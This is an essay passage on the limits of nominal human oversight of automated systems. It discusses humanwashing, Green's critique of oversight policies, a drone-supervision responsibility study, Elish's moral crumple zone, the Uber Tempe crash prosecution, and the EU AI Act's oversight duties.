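Wilson and colleagues call the misuse of such language "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. A company mentions a "human in the loop" to make its system sound safe, without explaining what the person does or whether it helps. Wilson and colleagues cite the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn. It excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies an incentive to describe their systems as having a human in the loop without saying more.

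Green (2021) made a similar argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which draws on 41 policy documents. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that they often cannot. Requiring human oversight therefore provides little protection. It may also do harm, because officials can accept a flawed algorithm if they expect somebody to check it. When the algorithm hurts someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who was supposed to check it.

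If Green is right, a nominal supervisor can be worse than none, because an agency without one would have to defend the algorithm itself. The argument also applies outside Europe. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

Sterz and colleagues reply that critics should not dismiss oversight before defining what would make it effective. They regard the evidence as mixed, citing studies in which people did catch automated systems' errors. Baum and Laux likewise argue that regulators need clear categories to judge whether a system complies.

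Definitions can expose nominal supervision if somebody uses them to test it. For the water tank, an inspector could test causal power by pressing the stop button while the valve is open. The inspector could then play recordings of normal and faulty operation to the operator. The operator with the green light would fail this test immediately. The inspector could also repeat the exercise at the end of a night shift and check whether the operator loses pay for stopping the machine.

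The results of such tests can still be disputed. If an operator catches 30 of 40 recorded faults, the true rate could plausibly be from about 60 to 86 percent, and real faults are rarer and less expected than those in a test. The definitions also don't specify what rate is good enough. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), standards for testing compliance with Article 14 were still in development. A weak standard could make matters worse by officially certifying supervision that is only nominal.

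Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show that evidence supports the planned human oversight. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval. This is compatible with Sterz and colleagues' conditions, which the agency could use to decide what to measure. The disagreement is mainly over what to do when the evidence is missing. Green would not allow the system to be used, which seems right where a mistake could do serious harm.

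### Responsibility without a choice

An overseer who cannot choose may not feel responsible for the result. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, the screen displayed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI disabled the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever participants did.

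People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six, whose ratings did not differ significantly from each other. The people with one action did not hold the AI's developer more responsible, however. They could reject the action, but that could not save the drone, and they did so in only about 3 percent of decisions.

Before the final crash, the AI had always left the correct action available, so people with only one action made the best decisions. Those with two did no better than those with six. Designers face a dilemma because the restriction improved safety only when it removed the person's choice entirely. If the AI is reliable enough to justify that, the company has little reason to present the person who presses the only button as being in charge. Feelings of responsibility do not settle who is responsible, but here they are consistent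 with Sterz and colleagues' conditions.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when a complex system fails even though they had little control over it. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

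Elish's explanation of why operators are blamed is partly institutional. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes her analysis of an accident caused mainly by how the pilots and the automation interacted. No certification covered that interaction, and the autopilot had not malfunctioned under the terms of its own certification, so the pilot was the only part of the system left to blame. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) adds that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue. To judge whether the blame is fair, it recommends considering whether the operator understood the situation and could realistically have acted differently.

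#### The Tempe prosecution

*Unsafe at any AUC* applies Elish's argument to the operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. Uber settled with the victim's family soon after the crash, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

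The operator had more control than Elish's argument supposes. The brakes and steering worked, and she could have seen the woman in time to stop if she had been watching the road. The job was monotonous, which makes lapses of attention likely, but she chose to stream a television show. She therefore at least partly met the conditions for responsibility, and it was reasonable to hold her to account.

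The treatment of Uber supports Elish's argument better. Uber had removed the second person from the car, disabled Volvo's emergency braking and rarely checked the recordings of its operators. *What's my role?* (2024), which maps the responsibilities in the case, finds the operator's monitoring blameworthy but also attributes failures to Uber, including inadequate risk analysis. Federal investigators criticised Uber too, but only the operator faced criminal charges.

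The case would fit Elish's argument much more closely if the facts were slightly different. An attentive operator might have been using the tablet to record an unusual event, as the job required, when the car's sensors first detected the woman. With the same reaction time and braking as before, that operator would have had to look up within about 1.7 seconds to stop before reaching her. The software's alert came far too late to help. If prosecutors had charged that operator and not the company, they would have punished someone for doing the job as Uber had designed it.

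The Patriot tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand is another close fit. According to Hawley, the director had the authority to prevent the shot but did not realise that the order would launch a missile.

#### Who gets the blame

Participants in the three studies in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) gave machine drivers substantial blame, often as much as human drivers in similar roles. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews other research in which people held even the occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible, in part because they expected the occupants to foresee the danger. If the public is willing to blame machines as well as people, the pattern Elish describes may come more from courts and certification rules than from ordinary moral judgement.

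Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act partly counteract that pattern by placing duties on the companies and agencies that provide and use a system, not on the individual overseer. They do not prevent a national prosecutor from charging the overseer after an accident. An overseer accused of ignoring a warning would need evidence of what the screen displayed. Article 26 requires deployers of a high-risk system to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, but those logs belong to the employer and may not record what the overseer could see.
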